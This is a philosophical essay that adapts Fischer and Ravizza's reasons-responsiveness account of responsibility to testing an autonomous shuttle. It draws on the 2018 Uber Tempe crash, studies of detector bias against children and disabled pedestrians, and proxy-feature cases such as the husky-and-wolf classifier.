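To defend their verdict that Fred is responsible but not blameworthy, Fischer and Ravizza first set aside people who are responsible for acquiring their phobia or addiction, since Fischer and Ravizza's theory would trace responsibility back to that earlier conduct. Among the rest, they distinguish irresistible urges from very strong ones. A person with an irresistible urge lacks control and so is not responsible, and the same is true of a person whose brain someone else is manipulating. Fischer and Ravizza call Fred responsible to mark that he, unlike these people, could resist his urge to stay inside.

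A person can be responsible without being blameworthy, because people can be responsible even for morally neutral acts. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a responsible person is a fitting target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, but that it can still be wrong, all things considered, to direct these attitudes at them. They add that a theory of blame might take account of how drastic an incentive Fred needs and, more generally, of which reasons a person recognises and which they act on.

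This defence is reasonable, though it gives Mele much of what he wanted. Fischer and Ravizza agree that it would be harsh to blame Fred, and the remaining disagreement is partly about what to call the difference between him and someone with an irresistible urge. They say this difference matters whatever it is called. Their case also depends on the fire showing that Fred could have gone out for the wedding, which a critic would deny.

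The defence works much less well for the shuttle. A low standard for responsibility does little harm in Fred's case, because we can still be lenient when we consider the separate question of blame. That second question does not arise for a machine. After a collision, the child's parents will ask whether the shuttle could have stopped for her, not whether it deserves resentment, and saying that it would have stopped for a lorry would not answer them. The suggestion to look at the whole range of reasons does carry over, because testers can record how extreme a fact has to be before the output changes.

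Fischer later softened his position, writing in 2006 that he could accept Mele's proposal to strengthen the reactivity condition so that Fred would no longer count as responsible. He imagined "spheres of responsiveness", where reacting only in the outer spheres might not be enough for responsibility. This is close to grading scenarios by their distance from the actual one. He admitted that the borders might be hard to locate.

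### Is a system's reactivity "all of a piece"?

Fischer and Ravizza rely on their doctrine that reactivity is "all of a piece" to get from the fire case to the wedding case. Todd and Tognazzini cite Derk Pereboom, McKenna and Gary Watson among the critics of this doctrine. In 2006 Fischer defended a modest reading, saying that someone who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to do so in a particular context.

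Fischer and Ravizza themselves considered a case that seems to refute the doctrine. Brown is addicted to Plezu, an imaginary and highly pleasurable drug, and would refuse it only for a strong reason that gave him considerably more energy or focus. Brown therefore seems able to react to strong reasons but not to weaker ones. Fischer and Ravizza deny this, saying that the extra energy shows a different mechanism is at work, so the case is not evidence about the mechanism from which Brown normally acts.

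According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKenna objects that they have no basis for preferring this description to a simpler one, on which a single mechanism reacts only to reasons above a certain strength. Their description also creates a problem in Fred's case. A raging fire would presumably give him extra energy and focus too, so a different mechanism would get him out of the house, and his leaving would not show whether he could have gone to the wedding.

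This dispute is easier to settle for the shuttle. Suppose the software has an emergency mode that disregards the timetable and brakes at full force for any large object within five metres. This mode is part of the software version, which the test holds fixed, so it belongs to the same configuration as ordinary driving. If the shuttle brakes only in emergency mode, then a single configuration reacts only to strong reasons, and defenders of the doctrine cannot reply that a different mechanism has taken over.

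A shuttle can also be unreactive to reasons that are just as strong as those it reacts to. Suppose the front scanner is connected directly to the brakes, but the side cameras are not. The planner can use the cameras' detections to move the shuttle over slightly within its lane, but the engineers have turned off braking for these detections because shadows kept causing false alarms. The operator's screen shows only the view ahead, and she can also hear passengers through an intercom.

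| Reason to stop | Component that registers it | Route to the brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Child in front of the shuttle | Front scanner | Direct |
| Child in front of the shuttle | Operator, on screen | Stop button, with a delay |
| Passenger collapses on board | Operator, by intercom | Stop button, with a delay |
| Cyclist crossing from the side | Side camera | None |

The shuttle will stop for the child but not for the cyclist, even though the cyclist's life is an equally good reason to stop and the side camera has registered it. An engineer would be wrong to infer from one successful stop that the shuttle can generally stop for the reasons it registers, and the wiring diagram would show the mistake.

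The inference is more tempting with a person because we naturally suppose that her reasons enter the same deliberation. When Matilda hears that her mother is hurt and somebody offers her $1,000 to stop dancing, we suppose that she weighs both pieces of news together and that the same capacity for choice turns the result into movement. If she can stop for the money, the connection between her decisions and her feet works, so it is at least plausible that she could have stopped for her mother. A machine need not have any such common point. Its designers can connect one sensor to the brakes and leave another unconnected, in which case the shuttle cannot brake in response to the second sensor.

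The picture may be too simple even for people. In *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath*, Ramirez (2015) argues that psychopathy gives us reason to divide receptivity into at least two sub-systems, and that reactivity then divides as well. Ramirez concludes that a mechanism-based theory must explain how separate systems combine into a single mechanism that can ground responsibility. If this is right, people are more like the shuttle than Fischer and Ravizza supposed, although we have to infer people's sub-systems from behaviour, while the shuttle's designers know where its sub-systems are.

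One of two ways to keep part of the doctrine is to treat each sensor path as a separate mechanism. When the cyclist crosses, the mechanism in operation is the side-camera path, which cannot brake for anything, so the test correctly finds it unreactive. But this no longer tests the whole system. The scanner and the operator cover for each other, and a path-by-path test would not count this in the shuttle's favor.

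In a machine, reactivity is all of a piece only from the point where the signal paths join. Every signal that reaches the brake controller uses the same pads, discs and hydraulics, so one good stop on a given road is evidence about the last part of every path that leads there, but not about the parts before the junction. Even after two paths have met in the planner, the software may give one of them less weight. Fischer and Ravizza's general claim about reactivity therefore becomes, for a machine, a claim about a particular design that somebody has to check.

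### What would a stronger requirement look like?

The obvious remedy is to require a reaction to reasons in more than one scenario. In *Reasons Reactivity and Incompatibilist Intuitions* (2005), McKenna suggests that Fischer and Ravizza could make the reactivity requirement strong enough to escape the objections but still weaker than the receptivity requirement. He cites Mele's remark that it would be difficult to specify how much weaker.

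Adding more scenarios would not solve the problem for the shuttle unless they differed from one another in relevant ways. The shuttle could stop a thousand times for children in front of it, using the scanner each time, and still drive into the cyclist.

Another of McKenna's ideas is more useful here, and it responds to an oddity in the theory. Suppose determinism is true and Matilda goes on dancing after hearing about her mother. We blame her for ignoring that reason. But if we keep everything the same, she will ignore it again, so the evidence that she can react to reasons has to come from other reasons, such as the $1,000. McKenna finds it ironic that a person's responses to *other* reasons should establish the control she must have for us to blame her for ignoring this one. Haji had already suggested assessing the same reason against different background beliefs, and McKenna says his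 own point is very similar. We might ask, for instance, whether Matilda would have stopped for her mother if she had not believed her brother was already on his way.

If a shuttle hits a child and its software is deterministic, replaying the recording through the software will produce the same collision. To find out whether the shuttle could react to a child, investigators have to keep the child in the scenario and change other conditions, such as the light, her distance or the number of other people in the road. If the shuttle would have stopped for her in daylight, they have learnt something about its ability to react to a child, and not only to other obstacles such as lorries.

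Waller (2014), in *Revising Reasons Reactivity*, responds to the case of Mele's agoraphobe, Fred, by refining weak reactivity to distinguish weakly sufficient reasons from strongly sufficient ones. The distinction is attractive because the trouble with Fred seems to be the strength of the reason he needs. We could apply it to the shuttle by ranking reasons according to how clearly they outweigh the reasons for carrying on. We could then refuse to treat a reaction to an overwhelming reason, such as a wall across the road, as evidence of reactions to weaker ones, such as a hospital's request to wait two minutes for a patient, which might be only just sufficient.

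This would detect a shuttle that stops only for emergencies, but not the missing connection from the side cameras, because the cyclist and the child are equally strong reasons to stop. People like Fred fail to react when a reason is too weak to overcome something that opposes it. Machines can fail that way too, but they can also fail because of where the reason comes from.

We could instead state the requirement separately for each type of reason. Todd and Tognazzini consider a similar proposal for receptivity, that recognition may be "part of a piece", so that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise them all. It would be strange if a friend could see that he shouldn't break a promise to Jim but couldn't see the same about a promise to Jill. They reject the proposal as a repair because somebody could be blind to a whole type of reason, such as other people's pain,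 and still recognise enough reasons of other types to pass the receptivity test.

That objection does not defeat a requirement that the system react to *every* relevant type of reason. A shuttle that never brakes for crossing cyclists fails this requirement, however well it does with children and collapsed passengers. But testers still need the idea behind "part of a piece" within each type, since nobody can try every cyclist, and the idea is less reliable for machines than for friends who make promises. The planner may depend on one camera for cyclists coming from the left and another for cyclists coming from the right. Testers therefore have to divide cases by sensor path as well as by moral reason. Six types of reason and three sensor paths would give eighteen combinations, and for each one the testers would need either a successful reaction or a good explanation of why the shuttle does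 not need one.

Todd and Tognazzini prefer to add a further condition, that the person be able to recognise the reason that was actually present. A parallel condition for reactivity would require a scenario in which the same configuration operates, the same sufficient reason is present, a component registers it, and the output changes as a result. Fred would meet this condition only if there were a scenario in which he left the house for the wedding itself, with his agoraphobia as it is. Fischer and Ravizza would say that he could have, but they could no longer use the fire to prove it.

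This condition suits an investigation after a collision, when investigators know which reason the shuttle failed to act on. Before the shuttle goes into service, testers have no such reason to start from, so they have to work through the types of reason one by one.

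## When does a system recognise reasons in an understandable pattern?

A shuttle that acts on every reason it registers can still be dangerous if it misses many reasons or registers them erratically. Fischer and Ravizza guard against this in people by requiring regular receptivity. A version for systems can keep both parts of their definition.

A configuration is regularly receptive to reasons if

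1. there are possible scenarios in which
   - (i) there is a sufficient reason for a different output from the actual one,
   - (ii) the same configuration operates, and
   - (iii) at least one component, human or machine, registers that reason where it can affect the output; and
2. these scenarios, taken together, make up a pattern that makes sense to somebody who knows what the system is for and how it should work.

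The reasons a system recognises must include some moral ones, as they must for a person. A shuttle that registered every timetable change and flat battery, but never a person in the road, would not meet this requirement.

The words "where it can affect the output" exclude information that is stored but never reaches the controls. Suppose a security camera films a child stepping in front of the shuttle and saves the film to a disk that staff check once a week. The system contains the child's image, but nothing that controls the shuttle's movements receives it, so the system has not registered her in this sense. When the side camera detects a crossing cyclist, however, its signal does reach the planner. In that case the system has registered the reason but failed to react to it.

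Receptivity has failed if the reason reaches the component that chooses the output, usually the planner or the operator, too late or not at all. If the reason arrives in time and the shuttle still does the wrong thing, reactivity has failed.

### What replaces a person's values and beliefs?

Fischer and Ravizza let a third party who understands the person's values and beliefs judge whether the pattern is understandable. A shuttle has no values or beliefs, so the third party would have to use the nearest equivalents. In place of values, it has a stated purpose, to carry patients between the station and the hospital without hurting anyone, and operating rules that set priorities when aims conflict. Its logs are the nearest thing to beliefs, because they record how the software classified each object. The specification also states what the sensors should be able to detect, at what distance and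 in what weather.

With these documents, a judge can understand patterns that would otherwise look odd. If the shuttle stops for guide dogs but not for pigeons, its purpose explains the difference. If it ignores people more than 60 metres away, the specification may explain that, provided 60 metres leaves enough room to stop.

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose that designers write down a "moral operational design domain", which covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. They note that a hammer can injure people, but that this is not an acceptable use of it. For the shuttle, the document would list the people it must protect and the situations in which it should not run, even if the software could handle them.

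Even a good document is a poorer guide than a person's values. A bus driver who cares about safety will apply that concern to a man asleep under the bus, even if no one ever mentioned such a case. If the shuttle's specification doesn't cover people lying down, the judge has to rely on ordinary moral sense. A document can also be wrong. If it required the shuttle to detect people only on marked crossings, a shuttle that detected no one anywhere else would still comply fully. Just as Fischer and Ravizza's interviewer would not accept a consistent delusion, the judge of a system has to be free to reject the specification.

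A person interviewed about why she treats two cases differently gives her reasons, and the interviewer can decide whether they make sense. Losing the interview causes a subtler problem, because engineers explaining why a shuttle treats two cases differently usually give causes instead. "The training pictures contained very few wheelchairs" may be exactly why the shuttle misses wheelchair users, but it doesn't make the omission sensible. If causes were enough, every machine that engineers fully understood would have an understandable pattern. So the differences in what a system registers have to correspond to differences in the reasons themselves, or to limits that somebody has openly accepted and can defend.

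### Properties that testers can check

Testers can turn part of this judgment into comparisons between scenarios. Coates and Swenson observe that one person can be more receptive than another by being sensitive to a wider range of reasons or by processing them in a more understandable way. The properties below mostly concern the second difference. A shuttle that registered nothing would never register two cases differently, so testers also need a list of the types of reason the shuttle must register.

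Let R(s) = 1 if the configuration registers the sufficient reason in scenario s, and R(s) = 0 if it does not.

A system that recognises a reason should also recognise a stronger form of it. If scenario t contains the same reason as s in a stronger form, then R(t) should be 1 whenever R(s) is 1. The concertgoer who would refuse to pay $5 million for a ticket but would pay $6 million breaks this rule. A shuttle would also break it if it stopped for one child but drove on towards six because its software merged six children standing close together into one wide shape and classified it as a hedge. Testers can look for such failures by adding children to the scenario one at a time.

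A similar rule applies to evidence. Making somebody easier to see should not make the system more likely to miss them. Real systems do not always follow this rule. According to the AASHTO Journal's article *AAA*, the American motoring organisation AAA tested automatic emergency brakes at night with pedestrians in high-visibility clothing. The effect of the clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

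Changes that have no bearing on the reason should not affect what the system registers. If s and s′ differ only in such a change, then R(s) = R(s′). Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not when only the humidity changes. For the shuttle, testers could keep a child in front of the wheels and change only the poster on the bus shelter behind her. If the software detects her in front of a plain poster but not in front of a picture of a crowd, the irrelevant poster is affecting what it registers. Rain is a harder case because it shortens a camera's range without weakening the reason to stop for her. A specification can reasonably allow for the shorter range if the shuttle also slows down in the rain.

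The shuttle should treat like cases alike. Suppose a patient on crutches and a patient in a wheelchair cross at the same place and speed, giving it equally strong reasons to stop. If it registers one, it should register the other. Somebody has to decide in advance which cases are alike, and that decision is partly moral. A child is at least as strong a reason to stop as an adult, and arguably a stronger one, because children are worse at judging traffic. The difference between children and adults therefore would not excuse a shuttle that failed to register children more often than adults.

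Finally, a reason should not be lost when one component passes information to another. Suppose the scanner detects a child sitting in the road and reports "stationary object, 60 centimetres wide". The planner prompts the operator to decide whether to continue, and her screen shows a grey box. She takes it for a bag and presses "continue". Each component has done its job, but the operator never learned that the object was a child. To check for this, testers have to follow one scenario through the logs and see what each component received. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make the related demand that the humans and machines in a system have compatible representations of the situation.

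Information can get lost even between two answers from the same model. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, showed street photographs to AI models that can interpret images. They kept the pictures for which a model had answered that the pedestrian intended to cross and that the crossing would be safe only if the car stopped. Then they asked the same model whether the car should stop. The model that yielded most typically answered "yes" 30% of the time, and the one that yielded least 1% of the time. The models were small and were given only still pictures, so the results are weak evidence about any car on the road. But a developer who checked only whether such a model noticed pedestrians would have missed the problem.

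### The crash in Tempe

The most thoroughly documented failure of this kind happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry and lit, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

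| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None, at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
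| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds; plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

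The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the software kept getting the woman's path wrong. The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its classification. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still have predicted from the woman's measured movement that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. As she walked steadily across the road, the software repeatedly restarted its prediction, treating her as either stationary or travelling along the next lane.

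The system registered the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, but it did not register that she was about to walk into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Because that was the reason to brake, the failure up to then was one of receptivity rather than a failure to act on a recognised reason, even though the sensors were working.

Several of the properties had failed. Each time the software changed its label for her, for example from vehicle to bicycle, it erased the evidence of her movement, even though something was moving towards the car's lane whatever the label. The radar had estimated her speed when it first detected her, but the software lost that estimate when the lidar (a laser scanner) took over less than half a second later. The software also did not assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian in the middle of a block, although somebody who steps out there gives the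 car as good a reason to stop as somebody on a crosswalk.

Fischer and Ravizza allow for mistakes, so one missed pedestrian would not prove that a pattern was irregular. The evidence against this system is stronger because its mistake came from rules that applied to every pedestrian in the same position. Engineers can explain each step, but the explanation does not fit the system's purpose of driving on city streets. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators had met people crossing mid-block, and Uber had trained them for this.

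Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through newer software, which kept an object's previous positions and allowed for crossings outside crosswalks. The newer version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because this was a different configuration, the result does not show how the old one would have behaved in other scenarios. It does help locate the fault, since the same sensor data was good enough for the newer software to recognise her as a pedestrian.

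From 1.2 seconds before impact, the failure was one of reactivity. Uber had programmed the software to delay emergency braking by one second because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. If the car could still avoid a collision after that second, the software would brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. Otherwise, it would only sound an alarm and begin to slow the car gently. The car would therefore brake much less for a person who was slightly too close than for one who was slightly further away, which violates the rule that a stronger reason should never count for less.

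Worry about false alarms is a fair reason to be cautious about a brief detection, but a weaker reason to brake gently when the hazard is still there after a full second. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when that one-second delay began. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at under 20 mph instead of 39, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

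Even so, the configuration passes the test of weak reactivity, because it would have braked for an obstacle it could still avoid. Fischer and Ravizza require a pattern only in what a person recognises. For a machine, testers should also check the output for a pattern, since this software detected the greater emergency but responded to it less.

The system could also have registered the woman through its operator. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. Nothing blocked her view, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Which reasons on the road she recognised depended on what was on her phone, which was unrelated to them.

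Uber's design relied on the operator to handle the emergencies that the software would not. But the software did not alert her when it detected the emergency and began to hold back the brakes. The alarm sounded a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact, so the software had detected a reason to brake without telling the person who was supposed to act on it. Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

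The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which might have saved the woman. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

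### Tony's blind spot

A system's pattern of recognising reasons may be good except for one gap. Todd and Tognazzini object to Fischer and Ravizza with the example of a person with such a gap, Tony, who slaps somebody to get a laugh. The victim's pain is a reason not to do it, but in no scenario could Tony, thinking as he does, see it as one. He can see everyone else's pain as a reason. He knows that slapping Jessica would hurt her, for example, and in at least one scenario he holds back for that reason. So he is weakly reactive, but it seems wrong to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see.

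Whether Tony is regularly receptive depends on whether his pattern of recognising reasons is still understandable with one gap in it, and either answer is a problem for the theory. If the pattern is understandable, the theory implies that he is responsible for slapping his victim. If it isn't, he fails the test whenever he acts from the same mechanism, so he would not be responsible even for slapping Jessica, whose pain he recognises.

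Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. The first holds that receptivity is "all of a piece", as Fischer and Ravizza say reactivity is. This would make Tony impossible, but it would also rule out every other local blind spot. The second, the weaker claim that receptivity is "part of a piece", would rule out Tony as described, but not a Tony who is blind to everyone's pain. They prefer the third, which requires that the person could have recognised the reason actually present. Tony meets this requirement with Jessica but not with his victim, so the theory gives the right answer for both slaps.

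The machine version of Tony is a shuttle that detects everyone except one group, such as wheelchair users. If testers call its pattern regular because it detects nearly everybody, they will approve a shuttle that runs into wheelchair users. Calling the pattern irregular does less harm here than it did with Tony, because failing the shuttle excuses no one and only keeps it off the road until somebody repairs it. Testers can also avoid the all-or-nothing choice by reporting results for each group separately.

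Real detectors rarely have a blind spot as complete as Tony's. They miss some members of a group and find others. Todd and Tognazzini's preferred repair is too weak for such detectors because it requires only one scenario in which the mechanism recognises the reason. A detector that missed nine children out of ten would probably meet that requirement for almost any particular child, because it would find the child in some light or at some distance. To test whether a machine treats like cases alike, we have to compare how often it misses each group.

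### Who do detectors miss?

The clearest measurements concern children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs in which they had labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults, and all eight missed a significantly larger share of children than of adults. At night they missed 63.20% of children and 37.72% of adults.

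Better detectors did not have smaller gaps between adults and children. Cascade RCNN, which missed the fewest adults, missed 5.12% of them but 26.57% of children, more than five times the rate. PRNet, which missed the most adults, missed 44.69% of them and 61.25% of children. An average over all pedestrians would not show this gap, because only about 3% of the labelled people were children.

Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the picture, and they show that the people the detectors missed also tended to be small. This is a plausible cause, but it does not make the pattern understandable in the sense that receptivity requires, since a smaller person is just as strong a reason to stop. Small size might excuse missing a child who is still far away, if the shuttle would detect her while it still had room to brake, but it could not excuse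 missing her at 10 metres.

The average gap between women and men was 1.19 points and not significant, but at night it grew to 3.37 points, with women missed more often. The skin tone gap was 0.44 points, also not significant. The Next Web (2023) reported a skin tone difference of 7.5% when the study first came out, so people who saw only the early coverage may remember the wrong figure.

Missing a child in one photograph would not necessarily lead to a collision, because a shuttle would see the same child in many successive frames, and probably with a laser scanner as well as a camera. The extra frames help less, however, if whatever hid the child in one also hides her in the next. The detectors in this study are also several years old. Newer measurements by age are scarce, partly because few datasets record age, and a miss rate for children can't be calculated without knowing which people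 in the images are children. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, still describes standard detectors as generalising poorly to children and traditional datasets as lacking age labels.

A person's posture can also affect whether a system detects them. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors, including versions of the more recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were biased against people seen from the side, and against people standing with their legs together or their arms straight. The bias against side views is the most worrying, because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. The woman in Tempe was side-on to the car, although the misclassifications of her came mostly from lidar, not from a camera detector of this kind.

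Gaps can also arise after detection. In another part of their study, Yoldas and colleagues had an AI model describe street photographs in which a pedestrian was about to cross. After checking the descriptions by hand, they kept 3,157 and asked language models to decide from each one whether the car should stop. They then added a few words about the pedestrian and left everything else the same. Every model had been told that the pedestrian was there, so a failure to detect the pedestrian could not explain any difference in the decisions.

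Qwen-3, a small model, stopped in 92% of cases when the text did not mention the pedestrian's gender, 61% when it called the pedestrian female, and only 10% when it described the pedestrian as paralysed. All the models stopped less often for paralysed pedestrians, but the gap was sometimes much smaller. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of them and for at least 99.6% of people in every other disability category. With GPT-4o, a much larger model, most differences between groups were not significant. These are not the strongest models of 2026, but Yoldas and colleagues chose small ones partly because larger ones are hard to run inside a car.

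The result for paralysed pedestrians looks like Tony's blindness to one person's pain, but the word "paralysed" might instead lead a model to predict that the person will not cross, whatever the rest of the description says. Testers could check this by also prompting the model to predict whether the pedestrian is about to cross. If the prediction is no, the model has made a factual error. If the prediction is yes and the model still outputs an instruction to keep going, the case is much closer to Tony's.

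## Does the system respond to the reason or to something that usually accompanies it?

Suppose the engineers test the shuttle in a yard before it carries any patients. In each trial, one of them walks in front of it wearing the bright orange jacket that the yard's safety rules require, and the shuttle stops almost every time. These trials cannot show whether it is responding to the people or only to the jackets. A shuttle that responds only to the jackets could kill someone in the street, where few people wear them.

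The reason to stop is the person in the road. A system that stops only because it detects the person's jacket is responding to a proxy feature, an input that usually accompanies a reason-giving fact but is not that fact. Regular receptivity and weak reactivity both require some component to register the reason itself, so this stop counts towards neither, even though stopping was right.

### Doing the right thing for another reason

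Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, draws a similar distinction for people, between acting in accordance with a reason and responding to it. Suppose Bernard orders a gin and tonic and is served petrol that looks and smells like one. If he happens to leave it untouched, he acts in accordance with an excellent reason not to drink it, but he isn't responding to that reason, because he doesn't know about the petrol and so it can't explain what he does.

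The right facts can influence somebody without influencing him as reasons. Safaei discusses a version of Kant's shopkeeper who wants a reputation for honesty because it is good for business. He pays close attention to what is fair, and this affects his prices, but presumably he would cheat if that paid better. In another example, which Safaei takes from Paulina Sliwa, Jean gives her friend a lift to work to spare her the embarrassment of arriving late for a meeting. Jean cares about her friend and does the right thing, but she might have done the same even if there had been a much stronger reason not to. It may therefore be luck that her motive agrees with the strongest reason.

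Safaei's solution, which draws on Errol Lord, is that responding to a reason means exercising a competence, a kind of know-how in using that reason. This competence doesn't require beliefs about reasons, since most children can respond to reasons before they have the concept of one. The account therefore extends fairly easily to a machine, which can be reliably disposed to stop for people without having beliefs about why it should. It also suggests how to look for the disposition. We could find out whether the shopkeeper responds to fairness or profit by finding a case where the two conflict, and whether the shuttle responds to people or jackets by presenting each without the other.

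### The husky and the wolf

The best-known example of a machine that relies on a proxy is a program for telling wolves from huskies, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use to explain tracking. In their telling, the program learns to classify new photographs without fail but turns out to be relying on snow in the background. They cite *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) but don't mention that Ribeiro and colleagues, who wrote it, made the program bad on purpose.

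Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They trained a simple statistical classifier on these photographs and tested it on 60 others. It predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

The researchers tested whether people would notice that the classifier was relying on snow. They showed ten photographs, with the classifier's answers, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten students trusted it to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations that highlighted the parts of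 each picture behind the answer. Only three then trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow. No comparison group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second chance to think.

The experiment is good evidence about the students but poor evidence that classifiers pick up such habits by accident, because Ribeiro and colleagues built this one in deliberately. Another experiment in the same paper is more useful for that. They trained a classifier on a standard collection of online posts to distinguish those about Christianity from those about atheism. It correctly classified 94.0% of the posts held back for testing, but only 57.3% of web pages on the same two subjects, where guessing would have scored 50%. The posts contained clues such as header information and authors' names, which were no help elsewhere. After Ribeiro and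 colleagues removed many of these clues, the same kind of classifier scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Someone choosing between the two classifiers by the usual test, accuracy on held-back posts, would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude from the husky example that a classifier must give the right answer in "a great variety of possible worlds", including snowy and green ones. Without that requirement, the snow classifier could satisfy both of Nozick's conditionals. If the animal had not been a wolf, it might well have been a husky on grass, and the classifier would have answered correctly.

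### The missile and the tanks

Their two military examples are less well documented. In one, the British navy supposedly mistook an Exocet for a friendly missile during the Falklands War. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven blame Goalkeeper, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, but give no source.

According to one rumour, HMS Sheffield's computers mistakenly identified the Exocet that hit the ship on 4 May 1982 as friendly. In Hansard (1983), the official record of the British Parliament, a defence minister calls this claim "without foundation". Other evidence supports the minister, who might be expected to defend the navy's computers. According to Hansard, the navy placed its initial order for Goalkeeper, a close-in gun, in May 1984, nearly two years after the war ended. Beedall, in *Peace and the Royal Navy*, writes that the ships sent to the Falklands had no modern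 close-in guns. He also summarises the navy's inquiry into the loss of the Sheffield, which found mainly human failings. An officer did not react when a nearby ship detected the approaching aircraft, nobody called the captain, and the crew fired none of the chaff that might have drawn the missiles away.

The story still works as an invented case. The missile's type would be a proxy for who fired it, and the proxy would fail once both sides owned the same type.

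In the other story, an army trains a neural network to recognise tanks but finds that it has learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven introduce the story with "allegedly" and cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that it "might or might not be fact". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no original source for any of them. The versions contradict one another about whether the network was meant to separate tanks from empty forest or American tanks from Russian ones, and about whether it really learned to detect the weather, the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. The essay traces the story to a conference in the 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked whether a network might have learned only to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Later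 storytellers seem to have turned his suggestion into a result.

The essay also notes that a 2017 article had already retold the husky experiment as an accident. All three stories are easy to remember and repeat, which may be why so few people have checked them. But the posts about religion show that the problem these stories illustrate is real.

### People rely on appearances too

A system that uses a proxy may still be responding to the reason. People perceive that a child is in the road only through signs of the child. A bus driver who brakes for a child has seen a small shape, a coat and a way of moving. Any of these signs can occur without a child, and any one of them can be missing when a child is there. If relying on such signs meant failing to respond to reasons, drivers would never respond to reasons.

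The test is how the system behaves when only the sign or only the fact is present. A competent driver may usually notice children by their coats, but she will also brake for a child without one, because she can use the child's outline and movement. If she slows down for a coat that has blown off a washing line, she soon sees what it is and drives on. A shuttle that has learned only about coats has no other cue for detecting a child without one, and no way of discovering that the empty coat is not a child.

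Some signs are harder than others to separate from the fact they indicate. Human bodies produce the shape, warmth and movement that sensors detect, so these signs are present almost wherever people are. Bright jackets depend on a rule or habit, and the snow around wolves depends on the weather. Even bodily signs can fail, however. A thermal camera finds people because they are usually warmer than the street, and it may miss them on an afternoon when the street is as warm as they are.

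Testers rely on bodily signs whenever they use a dummy. A dummy gives the shuttle no real reason to stop, apart from the cost of replacing it, so a shuttle that could recognise dummies might be right to drive on. The test is informative only because the dummy has features that real people always have. If the testers dress it in a bright jacket, the shuttle may respond to the jacket, which real people do not always wear.

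A proxy may be dangerous even if it has never failed in practice. If a hospital required everyone on its grounds to wear a bright jacket, a shuttle that stopped only for jackets might have a perfect record there. But that record would depend on everyone obeying the rule, and the people least likely to obey it include small children and confused patients, whom the shuttle most needs to notice.

### Is the reason in the street or in the software?

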